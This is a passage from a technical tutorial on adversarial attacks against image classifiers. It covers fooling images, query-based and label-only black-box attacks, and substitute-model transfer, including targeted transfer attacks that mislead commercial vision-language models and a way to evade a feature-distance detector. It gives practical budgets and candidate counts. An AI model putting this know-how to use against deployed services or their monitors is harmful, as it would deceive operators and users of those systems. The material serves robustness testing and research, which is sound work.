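A fooling image may work because of quirks in one network or because of something that many networks learn. To find out which, Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved CPPN images on one network and tested them on the other. On ImageNet, the second network gave the same label as the first to 64.4% of the images, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. Both networks were at least 99% confident in that label for only 6.1% of the images. On MNIST, the networks agreed on 46.0% of the images, and both were at least 99% confident for 27.3%.

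Fewer images transferred between different designs. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and 17.3% transferred in the other direction.

Using several networks together did not prevent fooling either. The researchers ran the search against the average confidence of three networks with different designs. After 4,000 generations, it had found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes, and the median confidence over all classes was 65.2%.

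A third way to make fooling images is to use the model's gradients, which requires white-box access. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average of all ImageNet photographs plus a little noise and repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that raised AlexNet's confidence in a chosen class. Confidence quickly reached 99.99%, and the images were mostly unrecognisable, though they looked different from both kinds of evolved image. Adding a penalty that pulled pixel values back towards that average made features of the class easier to see and lowered mean confidence slightly, to 98.6%.

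### Four predictions that failed

Nguyen and colleagues list four results that one might have predicted before the experiment:

- The images for all classes would look almost the same, because Szegedy and colleagues had shown that an invisible change can switch a label.
- The images would be recognisable, because Picbreeder's users had evolved recognisable pictures with CPPNs.
- The search would get stuck before it reached high confidence.
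- The model would give unrecognisable images low confidence in every class.

They write that none of these predictions came true. That is fair for the CPPN images, although some did resemble their class once the label was known. The result for the direct encoding on AlexNet was close to the third prediction, since the search failed to reach high confidence for most classes within its budget. The first two predictions were based on real results, but neither result showed what an unrestricted search would find. Even people who knew the networks and the encoding well had expected different results.

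Their main explanation afterwards was that these classifiers are discriminative models, which learn p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an image x. To do well in training, such a model only has to separate the classes. It divides up the whole space of possible images, so the region it assigns to "baseball" may be much larger than the part that contains photographs of baseballs. An image deep inside that region can get high confidence even if it is far from any photograph.

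A generative model instead learns the joint probability

p(x, y) = p(y | x)·p(x)

and can therefore also estimate p(x), how likely the image is to occur at all. For a pattern of red stitches, p("baseball" | x) could be 0.99 while p(x) was tiny, and a system could then discount the answer. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't test this, because the generative models of the time didn't work well on images as large as ImageNet's. The explanation accounts for the existence of confident mistakes far from any photograph. It doesn't predict which patterns will receive which labels.

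### Nearly empty images

The "baseball" image has stitches, so AlexNet may have been responding sensibly to a real feature of baseballs. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) ruled this out in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?* by using single-colour images with a few pixels changed, which they called sparse fooling images.

For a linear classifier with two classes, they worked out exactly when such an image exists. On a black background, every pixel value is 0 and adds nothing to the scores. Setting k pixel values to their maximum R adds R times the sum of the corresponding weight differences between the two classes. The image can therefore reach confidence M if

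ln(M / (1 − M)) ≤ R·(sum of the k largest positive weight differences)

For a confidence of 90%, the left side is about 2.2. If pixel values run up to 255, five of them are enough when their weight differences average 0.0017. The attacker can choose the five values with the largest weight differences in the whole image, so almost any linear classifier will accept some image of this kind with 90% confidence.

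Kumano and colleagues used differential evolution, another evolutionary method, on deep networks. Each candidate is a list of pixel positions and colours. In each round, the algorithm takes one candidate, adds half the difference between two others, and keeps the result if it raises the confidence in the target class. VGG16, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, gave a black image 0% confidence for "plane". Changing five of the image's 1,024 pixels raised the average confidence to 99%, both for "plane" and for each of the other nine classes.

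The method mostly failed on ImageNet. With five changed pixels and 500 rounds, almost no image fooled ResNet-50, and the dog and cat classes again did especially badly. A much longer search, with 1,000 candidates in each of 30,000 rounds, found a grey image with ten changed pixels that ResNet-50 labelled "centipede" with 91% confidence. This search required showing the model about 30 million images.

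SPOOF, the method of Gupta and colleagues, showed that a simpler search can succeed on ImageNet if it may change more pixels. It works on one image and one target class at a time:

1. Start with a black image.
2. Pick a random pixel and one of its three colour values.
3. Replace that value with a random one.
4. Query the model and keep the change only if confidence in the target class has risen.
5. Repeat for 50,000 queries.

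Gupta and colleagues also re-implemented both original encodings and tried them on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. To compare the searches, they counted queries per class. The original CPPN search made 400 images in each of 5,000 generations, which is 2 million queries, or 2,000 for each of the 1,000 classes. The direct encoding ran for 20,000 generations, or 8,000 queries per class. They then repeated both searches with 1,000 images in each of 50,000 generations, or 50,000 queries per class, to match SPOOF.

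In this table, the first figure for each model is the median confidence in the target class, and the second is the share of classes for which the search succeeded:

| Method | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original budget | 2,000 | 90.8% / 93.4% | 51.6% / 87.0% | 79.5% / 93.9% |
| CPPN, larger budget | 50,000 | 99.2% / 98.7% | 81.8% / 97.1% | 92.4% / 99.7% |
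| Direct, original budget | 8,000 | 25.9% / 65.4% | 28.7% / 81.3% | 95.1% / 100% |
| Direct, larger budget | 50,000 | 99.9% / 99.1% | 79.5% / 96.4% | 99.5% / 100% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.9% / 89.1% | 98.0% / 96.0% | 99.6% / 100% |
| Pixels changed by SPOOF | – | 2.35% | 1.25% | 3.62% |

The other methods change every pixel. SPOOF's 1.25% on ResNet-50 is about 630 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 image.

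The AlexNet results at the original budgets are close to those from 2014, so the early findings replicate. But the direct encoding's median on AlexNet rose from 25.9% to 99.9% with the larger budget. Its poor result in 2014 therefore came from a search that was too short or badly tuned, not from any ability of AlexNet to reject static.

A success in the table can have low confidence. The direct encoding succeeded for 65.4% of AlexNet's classes at a median confidence of only 25.9%.

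### Why the transformer was easiest to fool

With 8,000 queries per class, static reached a median confidence of 95.1% on ViT-B/16 but less than 30% on the two convolutional networks. SPOOF took 13,700 queries to reach a median of 95% on ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 was especially vulnerable to static and scattered pixels, but CPPN patterns fooled it less easily than they fooled AlexNet.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that there are many noisy images that the transformer classifies with high confidence. This describes the result more than it explains it. A possible cause is that vision transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images, but the experiment can't establish this because it included only one transformer, which also differs from the other two networks in size and training.

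The result weakens an earlier explanation by Kumano and colleagues, who attributed the fooling to max pooling, a step in many convolutional networks that keeps the largest value in each small area and discards its exact position. Among the small networks they compared on MNIST, the one with max pooling was the easiest to fool. But ViT-B/16 has no max pooling, so nearly empty images can fool a model without it.

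The transformer results also help explain why it was hard to evolve fooling images for the dog and cat classes. SPOOF's mean confidence was 75.4% on AlexNet and 79.5% on ResNet-50, far below the medians, so a minority of classes had much lower confidence than the rest. On ViT-B/16 the mean was 99.4%. Even if the dog and cat classes accounted for the entire shortfall from 100%, they would still average more than 95%. ViT-B/16 learned the same 1,000 classes from ImageNet, so neither having many dog photographs nor having many dog classes is enough to protect a model.

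### Training a model on fooling images

An obvious remedy is to train the model with an extra class for fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on MNIST. They added 6,000 CPPN images as an eleventh class, trained a new network, evolved images that fooled it, and added 1,000 of those to the class. They repeated this until they had trained 15 networks. Median confidence in new fooling images fell as low as 72.5% but was back at 99.15% for the last network, even though fooling images by then made up about a quarter of the training set.

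On ImageNet, one round helped a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 CPPN images, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, and trained a new AlexNet. The median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed the same. The new network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures into the fooling class, so it had learned the style of CPPN images in general. They suspect that this style is easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits.

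Kumano and colleagues found that such protection can be very narrow. They retrained VGG16 four times on black images with a few changed pixels. The final network recognised all held-out images of this type, and the success rate of new attacks fell from 99% to 19%. With a white background, the success rate was 99% again.

Gupta and colleagues found that retraining helped little even against images of the same kind. After they retrained AlexNet, its median confidence in CPPN images fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%. The drop may have been smaller than in 2014 because Gupta and colleagues adjusted only the last layer of each model, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole network. The clearest gain was for ResNet-50 against static, where the median fell from 79.5% to 2.6%, though the search still succeeded for 35.4% of classes. SPOOF reached at least 97% on all three retrained models, but it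 used 150,000 queries per class instead of 50,000, so retraining may still have slowed it.

### Destroying a photograph while keeping its label

The degraded CIFAR-10 photographs described earlier, which a model still labels correctly, come from a search in the opposite direction. Borji proposed it in 2022 as a link between perturbed images and fooling images. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that solves

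minimise loss(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε

where x is the photograph and y its correct label. Unlike in PGD, the attacker lowers the loss, and ε is the smallest change allowed. After each gradient step, the algorithm pushes any image that is still too close to the original out to the required distance.

*A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four versions of this attack on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. When pixel values changed by less than 16 steps out of 255, the network kept nearly every label. At 80 steps, it kept between about 65% and 91%, depending on the version. Three other networks kept fewer than 5% of the labels when the changes were large, so the images hardly transferred.

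In July 2026, Borji ran a five-person pilot to test whether the images were unrecognisable. The attack altered each image over 60 gradient steps, and ResNet-18's label stayed the same for every image. Each altered image was paired with a version containing random noise of the same L2 size. Participants chose one of ten labels or "cannot tell" for each picture, without knowing how it had been made. They correctly named 88% of the altered images at an L2 distance of 2.5, 37% at 8 and 8% at 16. At 16, they answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time, but that figure is based on only 12 judgements.

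At a distance of 16, the second network, VGG-11, still recognised almost half of the altered images but only 14.5% of their counterparts with random noise. The attack had therefore preserved some information about the class that another network could use. The five people did about equally badly on both kinds of image at this distance.

Transfer fell sharply from simple images to complex ones. A second network gave the same label as the first to about 97% of the images on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet photographs, and to none of the ImageNet images when the changes were even larger. Borji attributes the drop to the complexity of the task, although the networks, image sizes and amounts of change also differed. On CIFAR-10, images made for a small vision transformer transferred worst.

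The study is also relevant to the idea of discounting answers for images that are unlikely to occur. Borji tried a detector that measures how far an image's internal features in the network are from those of the training images, as a rough substitute for p(x). It caught every altered CIFAR-10 image made for ResNet-18, but only when the attack didn't take the detector into account. When Borji added the detector's distance, with a small weight, to the quantity that the attack minimises, detection fell to zero while the network kept at least 99% of the labels.

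Training against small changes gave no protection. One network trained on PGD-altered images resisted PGD on 45% of test images, but it still gave the same label to every image that Borji degraded. Tests that allow only small changes can't reveal this weakness.

### Choosing an encoding and a budget

Gradient ascent is a good first method for a tester who has the model's weights, because it reaches high confidence quickly. All the evolutionary methods above work only if the model returns its confidences, and the choice of encoding then depends on what the tester wants to learn.

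CPPNs suit a broad survey of a model's classes because they did well with few queries and their patterns can show which features the model responds to. However, they take far more computing time. With 50,000 queries per class on AlexNet, Gupta and colleagues needed 73.8 hours for CPPNs, 1.9 hours for the direct encoding and 0.2 hours for SPOOF. SPOOF saved computing time at this budget, but not queries.

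The direct encoding tests whether a model accepts static, and SPOOF tests whether it accepts a nearly empty image. For both methods, 50,000 queries per class is a sensible starting point on a convolutional network, though a few thousand may be enough to fool a weak transformer. SPOOF is also the simplest choice for a single class. CPPNs averaged 2,000 queries per class in a search that covered 1,000 classes at once, so a search for one class may need more.

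A search has stalled when the best confidence stops rising despite further queries. Plotting confidence against queries for each class reveals stalls that the median alone can hide when a minority of classes lag behind. Mouret and Clune point out that a place in a MAP-Elites archive may be empty because no suitable candidate exists or because the search has failed to find one. The same two explanations apply to a class stuck at low confidence.

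Kumano and colleagues found that, on a blue background, differential evolution failed to raise VGG16's confidence in "car" above 0%, even with 125 changed pixels. They then used gradients to change a blue image until its internal features resembled those of a real car photograph, and VGG16 accepted the result as a car. This shows that VGG16 was not immune to blue images, but the second method could change more pixels, so it remains unclear whether changing a few would have been enough.

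Before concluding that a model resists fooling images, a tester should therefore extend the budget, check that the random changes haven't become too small to matter, and repeat the search with a different random seed. Changing the starting image can also help. SPOOF did best from black, somewhat worse from white and worst from random pixels. If confidence still doesn't rise, the tester should next try another encoding or, if the weights are available, gradients.

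## Fooling a model seen only through its answers

Companies that offer image recognition online usually keep the model's weights private. Customers upload a picture and get back a label, sometimes with confidences, or a written description. Without the weights, a tester can't calculate the model's gradients to check whether a small change to a photograph would fool it. The tester can instead query the service with many altered versions of the photograph and use the answers to guide the search. Alternatively, the tester can alter the photograph using the gradients of a different model, called a substitute, and hope that the result transfers to the service's model.

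Querying is better when one particular photograph matters and the service allows enough queries, because the search can continue until it succeeds. Transfer needs no queries before the final test, so it is better for testing services that limit or monitor their traffic and for producing many altered photographs. However, any single image may fail to transfer.

### Changing one pixel

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed only one pixel of an image, but to any colour. They searched for the change using the model's confidences and differential evolution, the method that later found the nearly empty fooling images. Each candidate is five numbers: the pixel's x and y position and its red, green and blue values.

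The search starts with 400 random candidates and makes a child for each by the rule a + 0.5·(b − c), where a, b and c are three random candidates. If they have x positions of 10, 20 and 16, the child's x position is 12. As the candidates become more alike, the search makes finer changes. A child replaces its parent if it raises the confidence in the target class or, in an untargeted attack, lowers the confidence in the correct class. The search ends after 100 generations, or earlier if the confidence passes a set threshold.

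Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks on two versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. The version from the competition website Kaggle includes rotated, blurred and otherwise degraded images. The table gives the share of photographs for which one pixel was enough to get a wrong label:

| Network | Kaggle version | Kaggle version, random changes | Original CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
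| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

The figures for the original set are a better guide to ordinary photographs, because the Kaggle images were of lower quality and the sample included some that the networks already misclassified. Random one-pixel changes fooled two of the networks on more than 40% of the Kaggle images, so many of these images must have been close to being misclassified before the change.

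On ImageNet, the attack fooled AlexNet on about 16% of 150 photographs, with an average confidence of only 22.9% in the wrong label. The average search took between 12,400 and 25,600 queries, depending on the network. ImageNet images have about 50 times as many pixels, but Su and colleagues did not increase the number of queries, so a longer search might succeed more often.

They also argue that the linear explanation, in which tiny changes add up over many pixels, may not be needed to explain why models are so sensitive. However, the successful attacks changed each colour of the chosen pixel by 123 to 158 steps out of 255 on average, whereas the linear explanation addresses tiny changes. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) points out that a network can be vulnerable to ordinary perturbations but not to one-pixel changes, or the reverse.

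The class of the photograph made some difference. It was much easier to get a cat classified as a dog than as a car. For most pairs of classes, changing the first into the second was about as easy as the reverse. The exceptions, such as ships on one network, did not appear on the other networks.

### Random search with the model's scores

A search that may change every pixel slightly needs far fewer queries. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, showed that it doesn't need to estimate gradients either. Their method tries to reduce the gap

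score of the correct class − highest other score

and succeeds when the gap falls below zero. In the version for an L-infinity budget, the steps are:

1. Cover the photograph with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each colour by the full budget ε.
2. Choose a square at a random position.
3. Within the square, set each colour to its original value plus ε or minus ε, choosing the sign at random for each colour.
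4. Query the model, and keep the change if the gap has shrunk.
5. Repeat from the second step with squares that get smaller on a fixed schedule.

The first squares cover 5% of the picture, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. Their area halves after 10 queries, again after 50, and six more times by query 8,000, when the squares are 3 by 3 pixels.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 0.05 of the colour range (about 13 steps out of 255) and at most 10,000 queries for each:

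| Network | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

The query counts include only successful attacks on photographs that the network had classified correctly. The median of 1 for VGG-16 means that the stripes alone fooled the network in at least half of these attacks. Under an L2 budget of 5, the average number of queries rose to between 377 and 1,100, and the attack failed on 7.1% of photographs for Inception v3 and on less than 1% for the other two networks.

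The shape of the changes accounts for much of the efficiency. When the researchers changed the same number of scattered pixels instead of a square, with an independent sign for every value, the average number of queries for ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401. They attribute this to the way a convolutional network applies small square filters across the image, since a square patch covers more complete filter positions than any other shape of the same area. With 3-by-3 filters, for example, a 6-by-6 patch contains 16 complete positions and a 3-by-12 strip only 10. All three networks tested were convolutional, so these query counts may not apply to vision transformers.

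Square Attack can also find errors that gradient searches miss. On one MNIST network trained to resist attack, with an L2 budget of 2.5, the gradient search PGD reduced accuracy to 36.0% with 100 restarts, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

### When the model returns only a label

If the service gives no scores, a small change to a photograph usually leaves the label the same, and the tester learns almost nothing from it. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) solved this problem in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* with the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the model already labels wrongly and moves it towards the photograph while keeping the label wrong.

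An untargeted attack starts from random noise, and a targeted attack starts from a photograph of the target class. In each round, the algorithm first moves the image in a random direction that keeps its distance from the original photograph the same. If the label is still wrong, the algorithm moves the image slightly towards the original and keeps the result if the label remains wrong. When far fewer than half of the random moves keep the label wrong, the algorithm makes them smaller. The attack always has a wrongly labelled image, so the tester only has to decide when that image is close enough to the original.

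In one example, Brendel and colleagues started with an image of a Dalmatian and gradually altered it towards an image of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could clearly see a cat and no trace of the dog, but the model still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

Running the attack until it stopped improving took about 1.2 million queries per photograph on ResNet-50. The final changes were about as small as those of the best gradient attacks, with a median squared change of 10⁻⁷ per pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical change is about 0.08 of a colour step. Image files store only whole steps, so a tester who has to upload files can stop much earlier.

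The Boundary Attack also worked against defensive distillation, which hides the gradients. On MNIST, it needed changes about as large as for an ordinary network, and on CIFAR-10 about 1.5 times as large.

Brendel and colleagues tried the attack on two models from the company Clarifai, one that identifies brand names and one that identifies celebrities, using only the top name returned. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. Most of the squared changes were between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², which corresponds to a typical change of 8 to 25 colour steps, and this left slightly visible noise in some images. The researchers picked the photographs themselves and reported no success rate.

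An attack that needs many queries may be impractical. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) notes that Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, 1.2 million queries for a single photograph would take about 11 hours. A service might also block a customer who sends many similar pictures in a short time.

Chen and colleagues reduced the number of queries needed by using those that the Boundary Attack wastes. Once an image lies on the boundary between a right and a wrong label, their method sends the model a batch of copies, each moved slightly in a random direction. It multiplies each direction by +1 if the copy gets a wrong label and by −1 if it doesn't, then averages the results. The average approximates the direction of the gradient. The method moves the image in that direction, then uses binary search to return to the boundary at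 a point closer to the original image.

*ADBA* (2024) also saves queries, by comparing two directions of change at the same distance instead of locating the boundary exactly along each. If only one direction fools the model at that distance, it is the better one.

### Searching among generated images

These searches all change pixel values directly. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) instead searches among new images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator learns to turn lists of random numbers into realistic pictures. The set of all such lists is the generator's latent space. The generators in this study took 100 numbers for a digit or 80 for a CIFAR-10 object, along with the class to draw.

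The evolutionary algorithm treats each list as a candidate. It combines parts of good lists, adds random changes, draws the new images and queries the classifier. The better of two scoring rules was

2 − (gap between the two highest confidences) − (confidence in the correct class)

A truck scores 1.90 if the classifier assigns 0.45 to "airplane", 0.40 to "car" and 0.05 to "truck". It scores only 1.02 if the classifier assigns 0.99 to "airplane" and 0.01 to "car". The rule therefore scores uncertain predictions higher than confident errors, although the search found many confident errors too.

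With this rule, the classifier mislabelled 35% of the digits and 75% of the objects. These percentages include every image drawn during the search, so they can't be compared with the percentage of photographs that Square Attack fools. An evolving population also contains many close variants of each successful image, which can raise the percentage without adding new kinds of error. A simpler local search with the same number of evaluations found 78% as many mislabelled digits and 73% as many mislabelled objects.

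The search found far more errors in some classes than in others. It found 108,399 mislabelled 3s, most of which the classifier labelled as 9s, but only 1,698 mislabelled 9s. Such differences suggest which classes to test further, but they may come from the generator as much as from the classifier.

A latent-space search can vary an object's shape, pose and background while keeping the picture realistic, which a small pixel budget doesn't allow. But the tester has no labelled original and must take the class requested from the generator as the correct label, even though the generator may draw that class badly. Nesmachnow and Toutouh write that people could classify all the images correctly, but they describe no test with people. The search is also limited to images the generator can produce, and it can start from a given photograph only if the tester first finds a list of numbers from which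 the generator reproduces it.

### Making images on a substitute

The simplest substitute is a public model that does a similar job to the target. The tester runs a gradient attack on the public model and sends the resulting image to the target.

If no suitable model exists, the tester can train a substitute to copy the target's answers. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes how to do this without the target's training data. The tester collects a small set of images, gets the target's label for each, and trains the substitute on them. The tester then uses the substitute's gradients to find the direction in which its answer for each image changes fastest, and moves the image a little that way. After getting the target's labels for these new images, the tester trains the substitute again on the larger set.

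The set doubles each time, so n starting images lead to n·2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. With 100 images and nine rounds, that is 51,200 queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) limits the growth by letting the set double for only σ rounds and then adding a fixed number κ of images per round:

n·2^σ + κ·(ρ − σ)

The total falls to 3,200 queries if the set doubles for three rounds and then grows by 400 images in each of the other six. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) used 64,000 queries to train a substitute model for MNIST that classified about 96% of test digits correctly.

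Attacks using substitutes of this kind fooled models hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind, but only on simple data such as digits and traffic signs. Brendel and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet shown the method to work on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. A direct search would also be more efficient for a tester with a single photograph, since making 64,000 queries to train a substitute is worthwhile only if the tester will use it many times.

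### What makes an image transfer

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested how often images altered to fool one ImageNet network also fool another. They used five networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. When they altered the photographs to make one network give any wrong label, each of the others mislabelled between 61% and 95% of the results. The changes were large, typically shifting pixel values by about 23 on a scale of 0 to 255.

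When images were altered to get a chosen label from one network, a second network gave that label to at most 4% of them. Liu and colleagues then searched for images that fooled four networks at once and tried them on a fifth. Such images are less likely to depend on the quirks of one network. The fifth network gave the chosen label to between 11% and 46% of them. When the images were altered only to cause some wrong label, it mislabelled at least 94%, even though the changes were smaller than before.

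A similar architecture helped less consistently. Images made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than images made on two deeper ResNets did. However, the targeted images made on four networks succeeded most often when the fifth network was a ResNet and the four included two other ResNets. Evolved fooling images also transferred better between networks of the same design.

Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to each other, which makes transfer seem surprising. But on a plane through one photograph in the space of possible images, the region with the correct label had its boundaries in similar places for all five networks. One later explanation for such shared weaknesses is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

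Similar training data should matter too, since a perturbation built on a substitute can fool the target only through features that both models use. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022), perturbations built with four ImageNet networks left a bird-species classifier with 29.2% accuracy and a house-number digit classifier with 85.9%. This fits the expectation, since ImageNet contains many birds, but the two classifiers also differed in design and task difficulty.

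The method of attack can matter as much as the pair of models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred methods. They altered 1,000 photographs on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and counted how many each target mislabelled:

| Method | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
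| Fast gradient sign, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |

With ten steps instead of one, the attack succeeded slightly more than twice as often on ResNet-50 but less often on every other network, because the image became too specific to ResNet-50. Momentum steadies the search by adding earlier gradients to the current one. Random resizing gives the substitute a different version of the image at each step. OPS goes further by averaging gradients over many randomly varied transformations and small changes to the image.

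These percentages include photographs, sometimes many, that the target would have mislabelled anyway. One network trained to resist attack mislabelled between 39.7% and 40.6% of the images from the first three methods, so most of these errors probably had nothing to do with the attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) avoids the problem by using only photographs that every model classified correctly beforehand. According to the same paper, the common test with a single ordinary ResNet-50 as substitute can overestimate how well a method transfers, because changing the substitute can also produce high rates.

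Substitutes that were themselves trained to resist attacks work unexpectedly well. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared them with ordinary substitutes, testing each kind on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 32 pairs of models. Images made on the resistant substitutes lowered the targets' accuracy more.

### Transfer to current vision-language models

Many vision-language models contain an image network similar to CLIP, so public versions of CLIP are natural substitutes. A plain gradient attack still transfers poorly. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026), PGD images made one vision-language model, ALBEF, choose the wrong caption 94.8% of the time, but fooled three others only 21.9% to 33.8% of the time.

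Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, fooled commercial models at much higher rates, even with targeted attacks. They paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 unrelated target photographs. For each pair, they changed the first photograph's pixel values by up to 16 steps out of 255 until five public image networks, three of them versions of CLIP, represented it much like the second. They matched both the overall representation and groups of smaller patches, and varied the brightness and colour balance during the search.

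They then asked each commercial model to describe the altered photograph and, separately, the target photograph. GPT-4o rated how similar the two descriptions were, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as success. In August 2026, the results were:

| Model | Earlier method (MPCAttack) | New method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
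| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

With GPT-4o as the judge here too, the weakest method in the comparison scored only 0.1% on six slightly older commercial models. GPT-4o therefore seldom reported a match where there was none, so lenient judging probably did not inflate these rates much.

Processing the image before giving it to the model provided partial protection. In a smaller test on the six older models, the average attack success rate fell from 85.5% to 80.3% after JPEG compression and to 60.5% after a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

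The same images produced both the 55.7% and the 81.2%, so no single transfer rate describes an attack. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) also found that good transfer from one model to another doesn't imply good transfer in reverse.

### From a transfer rate to a prediction

A tester can use a substitute model to predict, before querying the target, that an altered photograph will fool it. The transfer rate is the share of these predictions that are correct. Photographs altered using ResNet-50, with ten steps and momentum, fool VGG-16 57.9% of the time but the vision transformer only 14.5% of the time, so for the transformer it is more accurate to always predict failure. Predicting which wrong label the target will give is even harder with a single substitute.

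The rate also shows how many candidates to prepare. If each has a probability p of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.145, this gives 19.1, so the tester should prepare 20 altered photographs. Other measured rates lead to very different numbers:

| Substitute and target | Rate | Candidates for a 95% chance |
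|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to vision transformer, OPS | 90.6% | 2 |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16, momentum | 57.9% | 4 |
| Five networks to GPT-5.6-Luna, chosen description | 55.7% | 4 |
| ResNet-50 to vision transformer, momentum | 14.5% | 20 |
| VGG-16 to Clarifai, chosen label | 2% | 149 |

The last rate comes from Liu and colleagues, who judged by eye whether Clarifai's answers were close to the target. With images made on four networks, the rate was 18%, which would reduce the number of candidates to 16.

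The calculation works only for different photographs, because versions of the same photograph may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, 14.5% of photographs might transfer in every version and the rest in none. Making twenty versions of one photograph would then still give only a 14.5% chance that any of them transfers. A tester who needs a particular photograph to work should combine the two approaches. Chen and colleagues describe a variant of the Boundary Attack that uses a substitute model's gradient to choose more promising directions and needs far fewer queries than the original.

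A transfer rate applies only to one pair of models, one method and one budget, and only to altered photographs.

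## Changing the object, the viewpoint or the scene

A tester can also change the scene in front of the camera instead of editing pixels. Examples include overturning a bus, dimming the light to dusk and putting stickers on a sign. A scene has far fewer adjustable quantities than a photograph has pixels, and each has a plain meaning, so the tester can describe a failure in words, such as "a school bus lying on its side".

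Many of these searches use computer graphics:

1. Describe the scene with a list of numbers for the object's position and rotation, the camera, the light and the background.
2. Render the scene, which means drawing the picture that a camera would take of it.
3. Query the model.
4. Change the numbers, either at random or in a direction that raises the confidence in a wrong label, and repeat from the second step.

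Three angles describe how an object is turned. Yaw turns a car left or right, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll tips it onto its side. Steps of 10 degrees give 36 values per angle, or 36³ = 46,656 renders per object, though about half are duplicates because different sets of angles can produce the same orientation. Adding three levels of light, ten distances and ten backgrounds raises the total to about 14 million, counting duplicates, so sampling at random is more practical than trying every combination.

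### Strike (with) a Pose

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, searched for poses of familiar objects that fool Inception v3. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, which included 20 vehicles, a traffic light and a park bench. They rendered the objects on a plain background so that the network couldn't guess the label from the surroundings. In ordinary upright views, Inception v3 named 83.2% of the renders correctly, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet photographs, so the renders' artificial look did little to reduce accuracy.

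The researchers then generated a million random poses of each object at each of three light levels. For the median object, Inception v3 gave the right label to only 3.09% of them. The rate ranged from 0.29% for a jeep to 49.88% for an umbrella.

These figures cover more than rotation. Only the object's centre had to be inside the picture, so some poses cut off part of the object. Others put it far away, and most of the correct answers were for objects close to the camera. The 97% of poses that Inception v3 got wrong therefore include some in which a person might not recognise the object either. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) found a smaller effect in 38 newer networks tested on objects in unusual orientations. Their accuracy fell by an average of 29.5% compared with upright objects, and the best network's fell by 14.5%.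 Changing the size of the objects as well made every network worse.

The light level seemed to matter little. For the median object, Inception v3's accuracy differed by at most 2.29 points between light levels, although accuracy was so low at every level that it could hardly have fallen further.

To find out how small a change was enough, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 correctly classified poses of each object and varied one quantity at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The table gives the median failure rate and the median of the smallest changes that caused an error:

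| Quantity | Failure rate | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
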